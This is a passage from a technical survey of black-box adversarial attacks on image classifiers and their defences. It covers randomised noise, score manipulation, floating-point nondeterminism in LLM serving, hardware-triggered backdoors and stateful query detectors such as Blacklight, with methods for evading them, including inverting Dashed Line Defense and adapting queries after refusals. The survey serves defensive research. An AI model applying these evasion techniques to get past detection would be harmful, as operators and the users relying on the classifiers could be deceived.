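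An error rate of 5% requires 1.23 times as many probes as error-free answers would, 25% requires four times as many, and 45% a hundred times as many. At 50% the answers contain no information, so no number of probes is enough. PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes than HopSkipJump, because labels are most random very close to the boundary.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tried the attack on published randomised defences, which added noise to the image, cropped and resized it at random, or switched off random parts of the network. On 500 handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, PopSkipJump's adversarial examples were about as close to the originals as HopSkipJump's were on the same networks undefended. The defences offered "almost no extra robustness" in this sense, but they did force the attacker to make more queries, and the group acknowledges that the increase can reach orders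 of magnitude. At the highest noise levels, an attack could take a million queries. An operator who limits or charges for queries may therefore still benefit from these defences.

### What the noise costs honest users

Random noise also causes mistakes on ordinary images. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) measured both effects on CIFAR-10, using PopSkipJump with a limit of 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 3.

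| Noise strength | Images that receive noise | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95% | 47% |
| 0.02 | All | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | All | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | All | 65% | 60% |
| 0.05 | Those with confidence below 80% | 94% | 59% |

The defence worked better at a noise strength of 0.05 than at 0.07, the setting that Zimmer and colleagues highlight. At 0.05 it gained 24 points of robustness and lost 13 points of accuracy, while at 0.07 it gained 13 and lost 30. Even at 0.05, few operators would accept a model that misclassifies 18% of ordinary images, up from 5% without the defence.

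The last row of the table shows their attempt to improve the trade-off by adding noise only when the model's confidence is low. Label-only attackers have to search near the boundary, where no class can have a probability much above one half, while most ordinary images get a confident answer. After the group adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy, 90% of CIFAR-10 images scored above 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the defence gained 12 points of robustness and lost one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the gain against PopSkipJump was at most one point.

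These robustness figures are probably too high. Each comes from only 100 images, and the attack seems to have been far below full strength. Against an undefended ImageNet network, it failed on 97% of images, even with 40,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 21. In the HopSkipJump paper's tests, the attack reached a median distance of 0.84 on an ImageNet network with half as many queries. The networks were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

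### Hiding the slope and moving the boundary

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest thinking of a randomised model as the deterministic classifier you would get by querying it on each possible image an unlimited number of times and keeping the most frequent label. An attacker who averages enough answers is in effect attacking that classifier. If the noise is weak, its decision boundary and adversarial examples lie close to those of the original model. Strong noise combined with a majority vote can move the boundary and even certify predictions, but this is a separate defence with its own drawbacks.

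*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, warns that a defence can make a model look robust without removing the nearby adversarial examples. Such a defence makes the gradient noisy, missing or misleading, so attacks that follow the gradient fail until someone designs one that works around the obstacle. The three researchers circumvented many randomised defences by adapting white-box attacks to cope with noise. Defensive distillation had failed for much the same reason.

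Their warning applies with particular force to defences that alter only the reported scores, because these leave the boundary exactly where it was.

### Withholding or rounding the scores

The simplest way to keep scores from an attacker is to return only labels. Attacks that use labels alone needed an extremely large number of queries in 2018, but have needed far fewer since HopSkipJump. Withholding scores also hurts honest users, who may need the model's confidence to decide when to trust it or when to ask a person.

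If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, a probe that changes the score by 0.001 will usually leave the reported number unchanged. But the attacker can use a larger probe, or look for the point where the reported score switches from 0.90 to 0.89. HopSkipJump's halving and averaging work at that boundary just as they do where the label changes. Rounding gives more protection when the model is so confident that every probe returns 1.00, since the attacker then learns no more than the label.

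Operators can also return deliberately wrong scores, which *The best defense is a good offense* (2017) proposed as a defence against attackers who train a substitute on a model's answers. The altered scores are meant to make the substitute's training fail, and the alteration only rarely changes the top label. The defence doesn't apply to services that return only labels, and labels alone were enough for the 2016 attacks on Amazon and Google.

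### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead defends against attackers who track the score of a single image as they alter it. As in Square Attack, these attackers keep a change only if it shrinks the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. The defence, called AAA, reports a margin that mostly moves in the opposite direction to the true one.

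AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ, which is 6 by default, and reverses the order within each one. In its basic version, a true margin L becomes

reported margin = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. For margins between 0 and 6 this is simply 6 − L. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2 and throws away a useful change. The reported margin stays positive, so the label doesn't change. AAA also adjusts the other scores to keep the model's stated confidence close to its real accuracy. Since it works only on the short list of output scores, it needs little computing time.

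A CIFAR-10 network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy against Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best earlier defence in the comparison, training on attacked images, reached 67.44%. But an attacker who knows about AAA can keep changes that raise the reported margin instead of those that lower it. Chen, Huang and colleagues anticipated such attackers and designed a second version, in which the reported margin rises and falls in a wave.

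Fu and colleagues found that the wave version of the defence was not enough either. Their attacker lowers the reported margin until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops, and keeps alternating. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, alternating this way reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with the wave version of the defence and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the basic version.

### Dashed Line Defense

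Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth stretch of the reported margin gives the attacker a direction to follow. Their method, Dashed Line Defense, therefore makes the reported margin jump between two lines. Within each interval of length τ, one line rises with the true margin and the other falls. The defence switches between them in very narrow alternating bands of the true margin.

With τ = 6 and their other default settings, a true margin L between 0 and 6 becomes either 1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L. Suppose the attacker has reached a true margin of 2.8, which appears as 0.96. A better image with a margin of 2.7 falls in a different band and appears as 3.69, and an even better one at 2.6 appears as 1.02. Both look worse than 0.96, so the attacker rejects them and gets stuck. Reversing the search doesn't help, because the attacker then gets stuck on the other line.

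The group tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four versions of Square Attack: the original, the one that alternates direction, and two that sometimes accept a change that looks worse. The table gives each defence's accuracy against the version that lowered it most, with 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
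| Random noise of 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA, basic version | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA, wave version | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

Dashed Line Defense performs best, but the attacks were too weak to establish that it is robust. The most damaging version was simulated annealing, which accepts many bad changes early and fewer later. This attack is weak even on networks with no defence, where it left accuracies of 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0%, only three to five points lower than with the defence. The random-noise row is also too favourable, because none of the four attack versions averaged the answers to repeated queries.

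The formulas suggest a much more direct attack, which was not among the four. For true margins between 0 and 6, the falling line produces only reported values up to 1.8, and the rising line only values from 1.8 to 6, so an attacker can tell from the reported value which line the defence used. An attacker who sees 0.96 can calculate (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8 and recover the true margin exactly. The same calculation works in every later interval, and a similar one undoes the basic version of AAA. Even if the operator kept the settings secret, an attacker could probably estimate them from the places where the reported margins jump.

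Fu and colleagues also considered but rejected choosing between the two lines at random. An attacker could repeat a query until two different answers appeared and then use the larger one, which always lies on the rising line. If both lines are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (the paper gives five). Always giving the same answer to a repeated query protects the operator against this attack.

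The defence makes confidence scores less reliable for users. With two classes and scores on the usual logarithmic scale, true margins of 2.8 and 2.7 both give a confidence of about 94%, but the reported margins of 0.96 and 3.69 give 72% and 98%. The label is right in both cases, but a user who sends uncertain images to a human reviewer would treat two nearly identical images differently.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

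AAA and Dashed Line Defense have no effect on label-only attacks, since they leave every label unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this for AAA on CIFAR-10 with the label-only attack SignFlip. ResNet-50 classified 20.5% of attacked images correctly without a defence and 20.4% with AAA. For VGG19, the figures were 6.4% and 5.7%. Input noise raised accuracy to 85.5% for ResNet-50 and 86.0% for VGG19, but SignFlip, unlike PopSkipJump, was not designed for noisy answers.

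A defence that preserves every label can never make a service safer than one that returns only labels, because the attacker can always ignore the scores. At best, it gives honest users their scores without giving attackers any extra help. That could still be worth having. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that label-only attacks need thousands of queries while score-based attacks need dozens, and they report that score-based attacks can halve a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy within 100 queries. The defence also has no effect on attacks built on a substitute model.

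### Counter-Samples

*Counter-Samples* (2025) returns to altering the input, but deliberately instead of at random. The operator can compute the model's exact gradient, which the attacker can only estimate. For each query, the defence uses this gradient to optimise a modified version of the submitted image that works against the attacker's goal, and the model answers for that version. The operator needs no record of earlier queries.

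The defence cut the average success rate of ten query-based attacks from 87% to 25.3% on ImageNet and from 96.5% to 32.3% on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.7% and 0.9%, respectively, far less than strong random noise did. It also held up better than other defences against adaptive attacks, but its designers built those attacks themselves, and AAA's wave version had also seemed safe until another group attacked it.

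Because the defence changes the model's input image, it can change labels as well as scores, so it can interfere with label-only attacks in a way that AAA and Dashed Line Defense cannot. However, it requires an additional optimisation for every query, including those from honest users. The reported success rates apply only to attackers who learn from the target's outputs, not to those who work on a substitute model.

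## Rounding differences between machines and the dispute over deterministic inference

A model's answers can vary even if the operator adds no random noise. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the total of a long sum depends on the order in which the machine adds the numbers. That order can change with the chip, the software library and the number of other people using the server. A small classifier that processes one image at a time on one machine will usually give repeatable answers, but most chatbot services don't, even when the operator sets them to pick the most probable next word every time.

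### A sum that depends on its order

Models store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 1, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1001, which rounds to 1000. Adding the first 4 gives 1004, which also rounds to 1000, and adding the second gives 1000 again. If the machine instead adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1009. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

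Real formats keep more digits than this, about seven for 32-bit numbers, so the errors are smaller. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, ran the same code on two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) to add up the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01. The exact total is 1. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905, because they used different multiplication routines that grouped the terms differently.

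### How other users' requests change the rounding

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the varying order in which a GPU's many cores finish is not the main reason chatbot answers vary, though it is a common explanation. A GPU returns exactly the same bits every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. The routines a language model uses to produce an answer also normally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the whole workload is the same.

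But the workload on a busy server keeps changing. The server groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together to make better use of the GPU. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial results. In the example above, one core would get 1000 and two cores would get 1010. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the change in results looks random to them.

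Thinking Machines Lab gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

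The company then rewrote the GPU routines, called kernels, that add up long lists of numbers. Its kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, ordinary software might divide 1,000 items equally among four cores, or among a different number when the load changes. The new kernel always cuts the list into blocks of 256, with a shorter block at the end, so the grouping stays the same. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

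### The falling cost of repeatable answers

These first kernels were slow. A server running the smaller model Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds normally. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. SGLang's developers still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

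One drawback is that the slower kernels slow down every request in a batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching SGLang to its deterministic mode reduced the output of the whole batch from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text with the usual fast kernels, then checks it for the users who asked for repeatability. The check recomputes a fixed number of tokens at a time, so its order of addition never changes. If a token differs, the system replaces it with the checked version, discards everything after it in that stretch, and continues from there. In the same test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second.

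Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation arises because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system sets which kernels the server will use before the service starts, and doesn't change them afterwards.

| Method | Test | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels (September 2025) | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 62% more time |
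| SGLang's deterministic mode (September 2025) | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 34% more time on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (January 2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 36% less output per second |
| LLM-42 (January 2026) | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 of 11 requests repeatable | 2% less output per second |
| Detent (November 2026) | Models of 30 and 70 billion weights, four GPUs | 4% to 17% more time per token |

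The older methods can be much slower on large models. In the Detent tests, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving, although the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a major Chinese model, also reports that its batch-invariant kernels add minimal overhead. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason for operators to accept varying answers.

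Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable only within one setup. According to Xin and colleagues, Detent's outputs match only when the model, deployment and chosen settings are the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that produce bit-identical results across GPU generations.

### Chimera examples

An image classifier can also give different labels for the same image on different machines. Frameworks such as PyTorch leave matrix arithmetic to a linear algebra library, such as Intel's MKL, Apple's Accelerate or Nvidia's cuBLAS. These libraries follow a common specification, but it does not prescribe the order of the additions. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for what they call Chimera examples, images that the same model classifies differently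 depending on the library.

Each library gives the model a slightly different decision boundary. Between two such boundaries there are thin pockets where the libraries disagree. It is hard to place an image in one of them because an ordinary file allows only 256 levels per colour, so most points in a pocket don't correspond to any valid image. The rounding differences also have no gradient to follow. The search therefore uses the model's ordinary gradient to stay near the boundary:

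1. Start with a test image and move it close to the decision boundary on one library.
2. Round it to a valid image and run it on both libraries. Stop if the labels differ.
3. Otherwise, compute a gradient towards the correct label on one library and towards a different label on the other.
4. Move the unrounded image along the average of the two gradients and go back to step 2.

The two gradients pull the image in different directions, which keeps it near the boundary while the search tries one valid image after another. The group allowed up to 3,000 steps for each image and tested every pair of six libraries. The table gives the range of success rates across pairs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

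| Images | Two CPU libraries | A CPU library and Nvidia's GPU library |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

The GPU results for the two sets of photographs are probably so high because those networks use convolutions. PyTorch appears to run the same convolution code with all the CPU libraries, so the choice of library affects only the calculations in the network's last layers, while the GPU has its own convolution code.

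The rates measure how often a deliberate search for conflicting labels succeeds, not how often ordinary images get them. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues note that rounding differences rarely affect ordinary predictions. The search also needed the model's weights and access to both libraries.

Pockets between CPU libraries rarely extended more than 100 units in the last place (one unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers). For a fairly bright pixel, that is less than a six-hundredth of one brightness step in an image file. On CIFAR-10, some pockets between a CPU and a GPU library extended up to 100,000 units, or about one and a half brightness steps. A search restricted to valid images is far more likely to find a pocket of that size than a smaller one.

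Training on attacked images did not remove the problem, because it moves the boundary but leaves the pockets along it. Möller and colleagues instead propose adding a small amount of noise to each input, computed from the input and a secret key. The model stays deterministic, but an attacker without the key can't predict where the noise will move the image. With noise about as large as the pockets, the attack's success rate fell from 19.2% to zero on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.3% to zero for pairs with the GPU library and from 18.0% to 0.7% for CPU pairs. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

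The attacker in this test knew the defence but had to guess the key, and did not try candidate images on the protected systems. An attacker who could query both machines might still find an image they classify differently by submitting many images close to the boundary. The noise is also far too weak to stop ordinary adversarial examples, which usually lie well beyond any pocket.

### One set of weights, several decision functions

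Möller, Imgrund and colleagues conclude that a trained model is a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. They write the model's label for an input x on hardware h as F(x; h). To show that this can matter, they altered a model's weights so that one chosen photograph received different labels on two GPUs. They first moved the decision boundary close to the photograph, then reordered some weights or flipped a few bits until the labels differed. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of devices, except for one pair that produced identical bits on one of the networks. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their accuracy.

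This attacker tampers with the model before the operator installs it, so the result doesn't show that someone could do the same at test time. But inspection can miss the attack, because an operator who checks a suspicious image on a development machine may see the correct label while the production machine gives the wrong one. Kernels that return the same bits on all hardware would make the two machines agree.

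### When the order really is left to chance

In some GPU programs, the order of addition can vary from run to run because they use atomic additions, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready. Language model inference normally doesn't use atomic additions, but a common software library for graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, uses them by default.

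*Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) measured how rounding differences affect a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, using 64-bit numbers. For points exactly on the boundary, where the true score is zero, 1,000 identical runs gave scores within about one billionth of zero. Simulations of other possible orders of addition gave scores that spread about three times as far. No order could change the label of a point more than 2.4 billionths from the boundary. Formats with fewer digits gave larger ranges.

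An attacker who shares the GPU can influence the order of operations. Researchers ran matrix multiplications in the background and tuned their size until the timing favoured the label they wanted. Points very near the decision boundary then received that label at least 82.7% of the time.

They then tested graph networks on 500 items that they had already altered with an ordinary adversarial attack. The networks classified 316 correctly on average when the order of addition was fixed. The average was still 316 when the order varied, even though the group counted an item as wrong if a network misclassified it in any of 10,000 runs. The tuned background workload reduced the average to 303. They estimate that robustness tests that ignore the order of addition may overstate accuracy by up to 4.6%. The drop of 13 items is smaller than the standard deviation across their 100 trained networks, which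 was about 20. Still, the experiment suggests that accidental variation in the order is nearly harmless, and that variation matters mainly when someone can steer it.

### The arguments for and against determinism

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) opposes deterministic inference as a default for language models. A language model gives probabilities to many possible answers, and the paper argues that a single repeatable answer hides the rest. Asking each question only once in testing may miss a dangerous answer that appears once in a hundred attempts. The paper also argues that determinism helps attackers, because an exploit that works once will work every time.

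Their point about testing is good, but it supports sampling many answers, which deterministic kernels still allow. SGLang's deterministic mode lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The same prompt and seed always give the same answer, but a new seed can change it. An operator could therefore choose a fresh secret seed for every request and record it. Attackers would still face varying answers, but the operator could reproduce any of them later. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish accidental rounding differences from deliberate sampling, and much of their evidence concerns deliberate sampling.

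Variation also protects less than the argument about exploits suggests. If an exploit works half the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Unreliability is a serious obstacle only when each failure has serious consequences for the attacker.

Supporters of determinism mostly want exactly repeatable results. Gond and colleagues list evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that worked before. An operator who repairs a model after an attack needs to know that the repair, and not a lighter load on the server, made the attack fail. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In the 16-bit format that language models commonly use, accuracy on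 a mathematics test varied by up to 9%. That much variation could easily hide the benefit of a modest defence.

Exact repetition also lets outsiders check a provider's claims. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same deployment and settings can rerun a request and compare the outputs bit for bit. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can audit a huge model by reading its weights, so the practical check is to confirm that the declared inputs produce the published result. Hatta is mainly concerned with the process of building a model, which is harder to reproduce than a single answer.

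The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. Gond and colleagues think that many uses don't need it and that some benefit from variety, so LLM-42 lets users request repeatable output for individual prompts.

### How much protection rounding gives

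Rounding differences would hinder an attacker only if they were large compared with the score changes that the attack measures. For image classifiers they are usually far smaller. The two GPUs that added up 10,000 squares differed by about 0.0000009. In the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of 0.01, changing a single pixel by one brightness step moves the score by 0.00004, about 40 times as much, and an attack that changes thousands of pixels moves it much further. An attacker may need many repeated queries to average out deliberate noise, but would hardly need to average out rounding differences. Deep networks accumulate more rounding error than a single sum, so the margin will often be smaller, but it is still ample for most attacks.

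HopSkipJump may be an exception in its original form, because its probes are very short. If the score changes at a rate of about 1 across the boundary, a probe on a large photograph may change the score by only about 0.0000001, which rounding could hide. The attacker can avoid this by using longer probes.

Language models' outputs vary more because the models usually run with fewer digits. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times in changing batches and compared the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was greatest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where several tokens are plausible, and it grew with batch size. An attacker who tracks the probability of an uncertain word could therefore face as much noise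 as some defences deliberately add.

This noise is still a poor defence, because the operator neither controls it nor keeps it secret. It shrinks when the model is confident, and it may vanish when the server has little traffic, since batches of the same size generally use the same order of addition. An attacker with a copy of the weights can avoid it by running one request at a time. It also does nothing against an adversarial example that lies well past the boundary, and attackers have good reason to push their examples that far.

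Rounding affects long generated text much more than it affects a single label. A classifier makes one decision, which rounding can change only if the two highest scores are nearly tied. A chatbot makes a decision for every token, and each choice affects all the later ones. If rounding changed one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change. Gond and colleagues found that answers often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

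Different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different answer, though. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. With ordinary kernels, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. An attack meant to make a chatbot produce one exact passage may therefore be unreliable. The altered photographs that make chatbots describe the wrong object should be much less affected. They change what the language model receives from the image encoder, and slightly different wording will usually still describe the wrong object.

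## Detecting attack queries: Blacklight and its successors

An operator can also monitor the queries without changing the model's answers. HopSkipJump and similar attacks send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which honest users rarely do. In stateful detection, the operator keeps a record of past queries and flags new ones that look like steps of an attack. The detector doesn't have to determine whether a single image is adversarial, which had proved very difficult. But it can't detect an attack that sends no trial queries.

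### One record per account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this kind. It keeps a separate record of queries for each user account. A small neural network, the encoder, turns every submitted image into a list of 256 numbers. It was trained to produce similar lists for an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different lists for different images. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen et al. set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would raise a false alarm.

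The defence was judged by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. In tests, two label-only attacks aimed for a chosen wrong label within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and both eventually succeeded every time. The Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms in about 14,720 queries, and the label-only version of NES set off 6,377 in about 325,200, or about one alarm every 51 queries for each attack. The detector can't react any faster, because it needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison and clears the record after each alarm.

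The group also tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries. The best disguise used a neural network that produced varied copies of an image while preserving its label. With this disguise, NES succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms.

This protection depends on accounts being expensive and attacks being slow. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran newer attacks against the same detector. HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts on average. SurFree needed three and Square Attack two, although for these two attacks any wrong label counted as success.

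### Blacklight's fingerprints

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) is designed to stop attackers who use multiple accounts. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker who opened a new account after every ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Blacklight therefore compares each query with all earlier queries from every account, and refuses individual suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. The 2019 method is too slow to search that many queries. With a million small images on record, it took 12 seconds to check a query that the classifier could answer in 0.05 seconds.

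Blacklight speeds up the comparison by reducing each image to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the image and reduce the brightness scale to six levels, each about 50 steps wide.
2. Write the image's 3,072 colour values in a row and cut the row into overlapping windows of 20 values. Each window starts one value after the previous one, which gives 3,053 windows.
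3. Put each window through a cryptographic hash function. This turns the window into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same window.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Look for these numbers in the stored fingerprints. If any earlier image shares more than 25 of them, refuse the query.

If an attacker changes every colour value by one brightness step, about one value in 50 moves to a different level, so a window of 20 values has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying the same. About 33 of the fingerprint's 50 numbers will match the original's, and Blacklight will refuse the query. Unrelated photographs share very few windows. The attacker can't predict which windows will end up in the fingerprint, because that depends on the hash function and the operator's secret values.

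Li, Shan and colleagues tested eight attacks on four datasets. Every attack aimed to make the model give a chosen wrong label. Most of the attacks usually succeeded without Blacklight, but none succeeded within 100,000 queries when it was in place, even though the attackers kept going after each refusal. The table shows four of the attacks on ImageNet.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Queries before first detection | Share of queries detected |
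|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |

Blacklight raised few false alarms, flagging 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of the frames from a collection of face videos, where neighbouring frames are alike.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

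Feng and colleagues noticed that an attacker can learn from refusals. A refusal means that a query was too similar to an earlier one, while a normal answer means that it was different enough. The attacker can use this information to make the queries only as different as they need to be to avoid refusal. The queries stay informative as long as the decision boundary keeps roughly the same direction over the larger distances between them.

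Li, Shan and colleagues had already tested attackers who knew Blacklight's settings and altered every query enough to escape detection. Those attacks failed because such large alterations made the model's answers useless for the search. The attackers in Feng's study didn't need to know the settings, or even that a detector was present.

They adapted six attacks in this way. On CIFAR-10, the original versions never succeeded against Blacklight, but the adapted versions succeeded on 81% to 99% of images. On ImageNet, the adapted versions' success rates ranged from 38% for the Boundary Attack to 100% for NES. At the prices of commercial services, a successful attack cost between $1 and $18.

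The detector did not slow these attacks much either. The adapted HopSkipJump needed 1,615 queries on average for a CIFAR-10 image and 27,620 for an ImageNet one. In the Blacklight tests, ordinary HopSkipJump needed 1,205 and 12,402 with no detector. The two groups used similar networks and the same budget, so Blacklight seems to have increased the number of queries needed for a successful attack by a factor of little more than two at most.

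### Three successors

Three later detectors held up against the adapted attacks in their designers' own tests. Each compares something different.

GWAD, which Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) introduced in *Mind the Gap*, ignores the images and looks at the changes between them. If xᵢ is the i-th query, the change is δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, and GWAD computes the cosine of the angle between each change and the one before. Suppose HopSkipJump sends three probes, x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the u's are random directions of the same length. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, so the only part the changes have in common is u₂, with opposite signs. Each change is √2 times as long as a single u, so the cosine is

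−1 / (√2 × √2) = −0.5

NES adds each random pattern to the image and then subtracts it, which gives a cosine of about −0.71. Honest queries give widely scattered cosines. GWAD collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, and a small neural network decides whether the histogram looks like an attack and, if so, which one. Park and colleagues trained the network on six attacks, and it detected more than 99% of the query sequences from each, including on classifiers it had not seen in training. GWAD stores very little, but it needs 258 queries to fill the histogram.

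*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector, QPA, that builds a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided the similarity is high enough. An attack forms a tree, with a cluster of probes around one image, a step to the next image and another cluster there. QPA adds up the similarities along the links in each connected group, so a long series of only moderately similar queries still gets a high total. A statistical test picks out the groups with unusually high totals, and a neural network then checks their shape. QPA raises its first alarm after about 20 queries on average, compared with five for Blacklight in the same tests, and flags 0.04% of legitimate queries. The adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA and 77.63% against Blacklight.

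Blacklight also did much worse against ordinary attacks in these tests than its designers had reported. It detected only 5% of SurFree's queries on ImageNet, compared with the reported 97.6%. One likely reason is that the attacker's goal had changed from producing a particular wrong label to producing any wrong label.

*AdvQDet* (2024) returns to comparing individual images, but with a much stronger encoder. It adapts CLIP, the public encoder that attackers use as a substitute for those in chatbots, so that an image and its adversarially altered copies get similar features. If a new image's features are close enough to those of any earlier one, the detector raises an alarm. It then returns the answer the model gave to the earlier image rather than refusing the query, so an attacker who compares two similar images learns nothing about the difference between them. AdvQDet typically raises its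 first alarm after three queries.

| Detector | What it compares | Queries before an alarm | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) | A query with its 50 nearest neighbours from the same account | 51 | 256 numbers per query |
| Blacklight (2022) | Hashes of short stretches of the image | 2 to 8 for most attacks | About 2 GB per million queries |
| GWAD (2025) | The directions of successive changes | 258 to fill its histogram | The last 256 cosines |
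| QPA (2024) | Groups of linked queries | About 20 | Suspicious groups in memory, the rest on disk |
| AdvQDet (2024) | Features from an adapted CLIP encoder | 3 | About 95 GB per 100 million queries |

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) retested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They confirmed that Feng's method largely fails against the two they tried it on, with a success rate of 0% against AdvQDet and 4% against QPA. The rate against QPA rose to 7% when they repeated the attack from different random starting points. But other attacks succeeded far more often.

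GWAD failed against ordinary Square Attack, which was not among the six attacks it was trained on. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD detected only 0.7% of the attack's queries. The histogram seems to identify known attacks rather than attacks in general.

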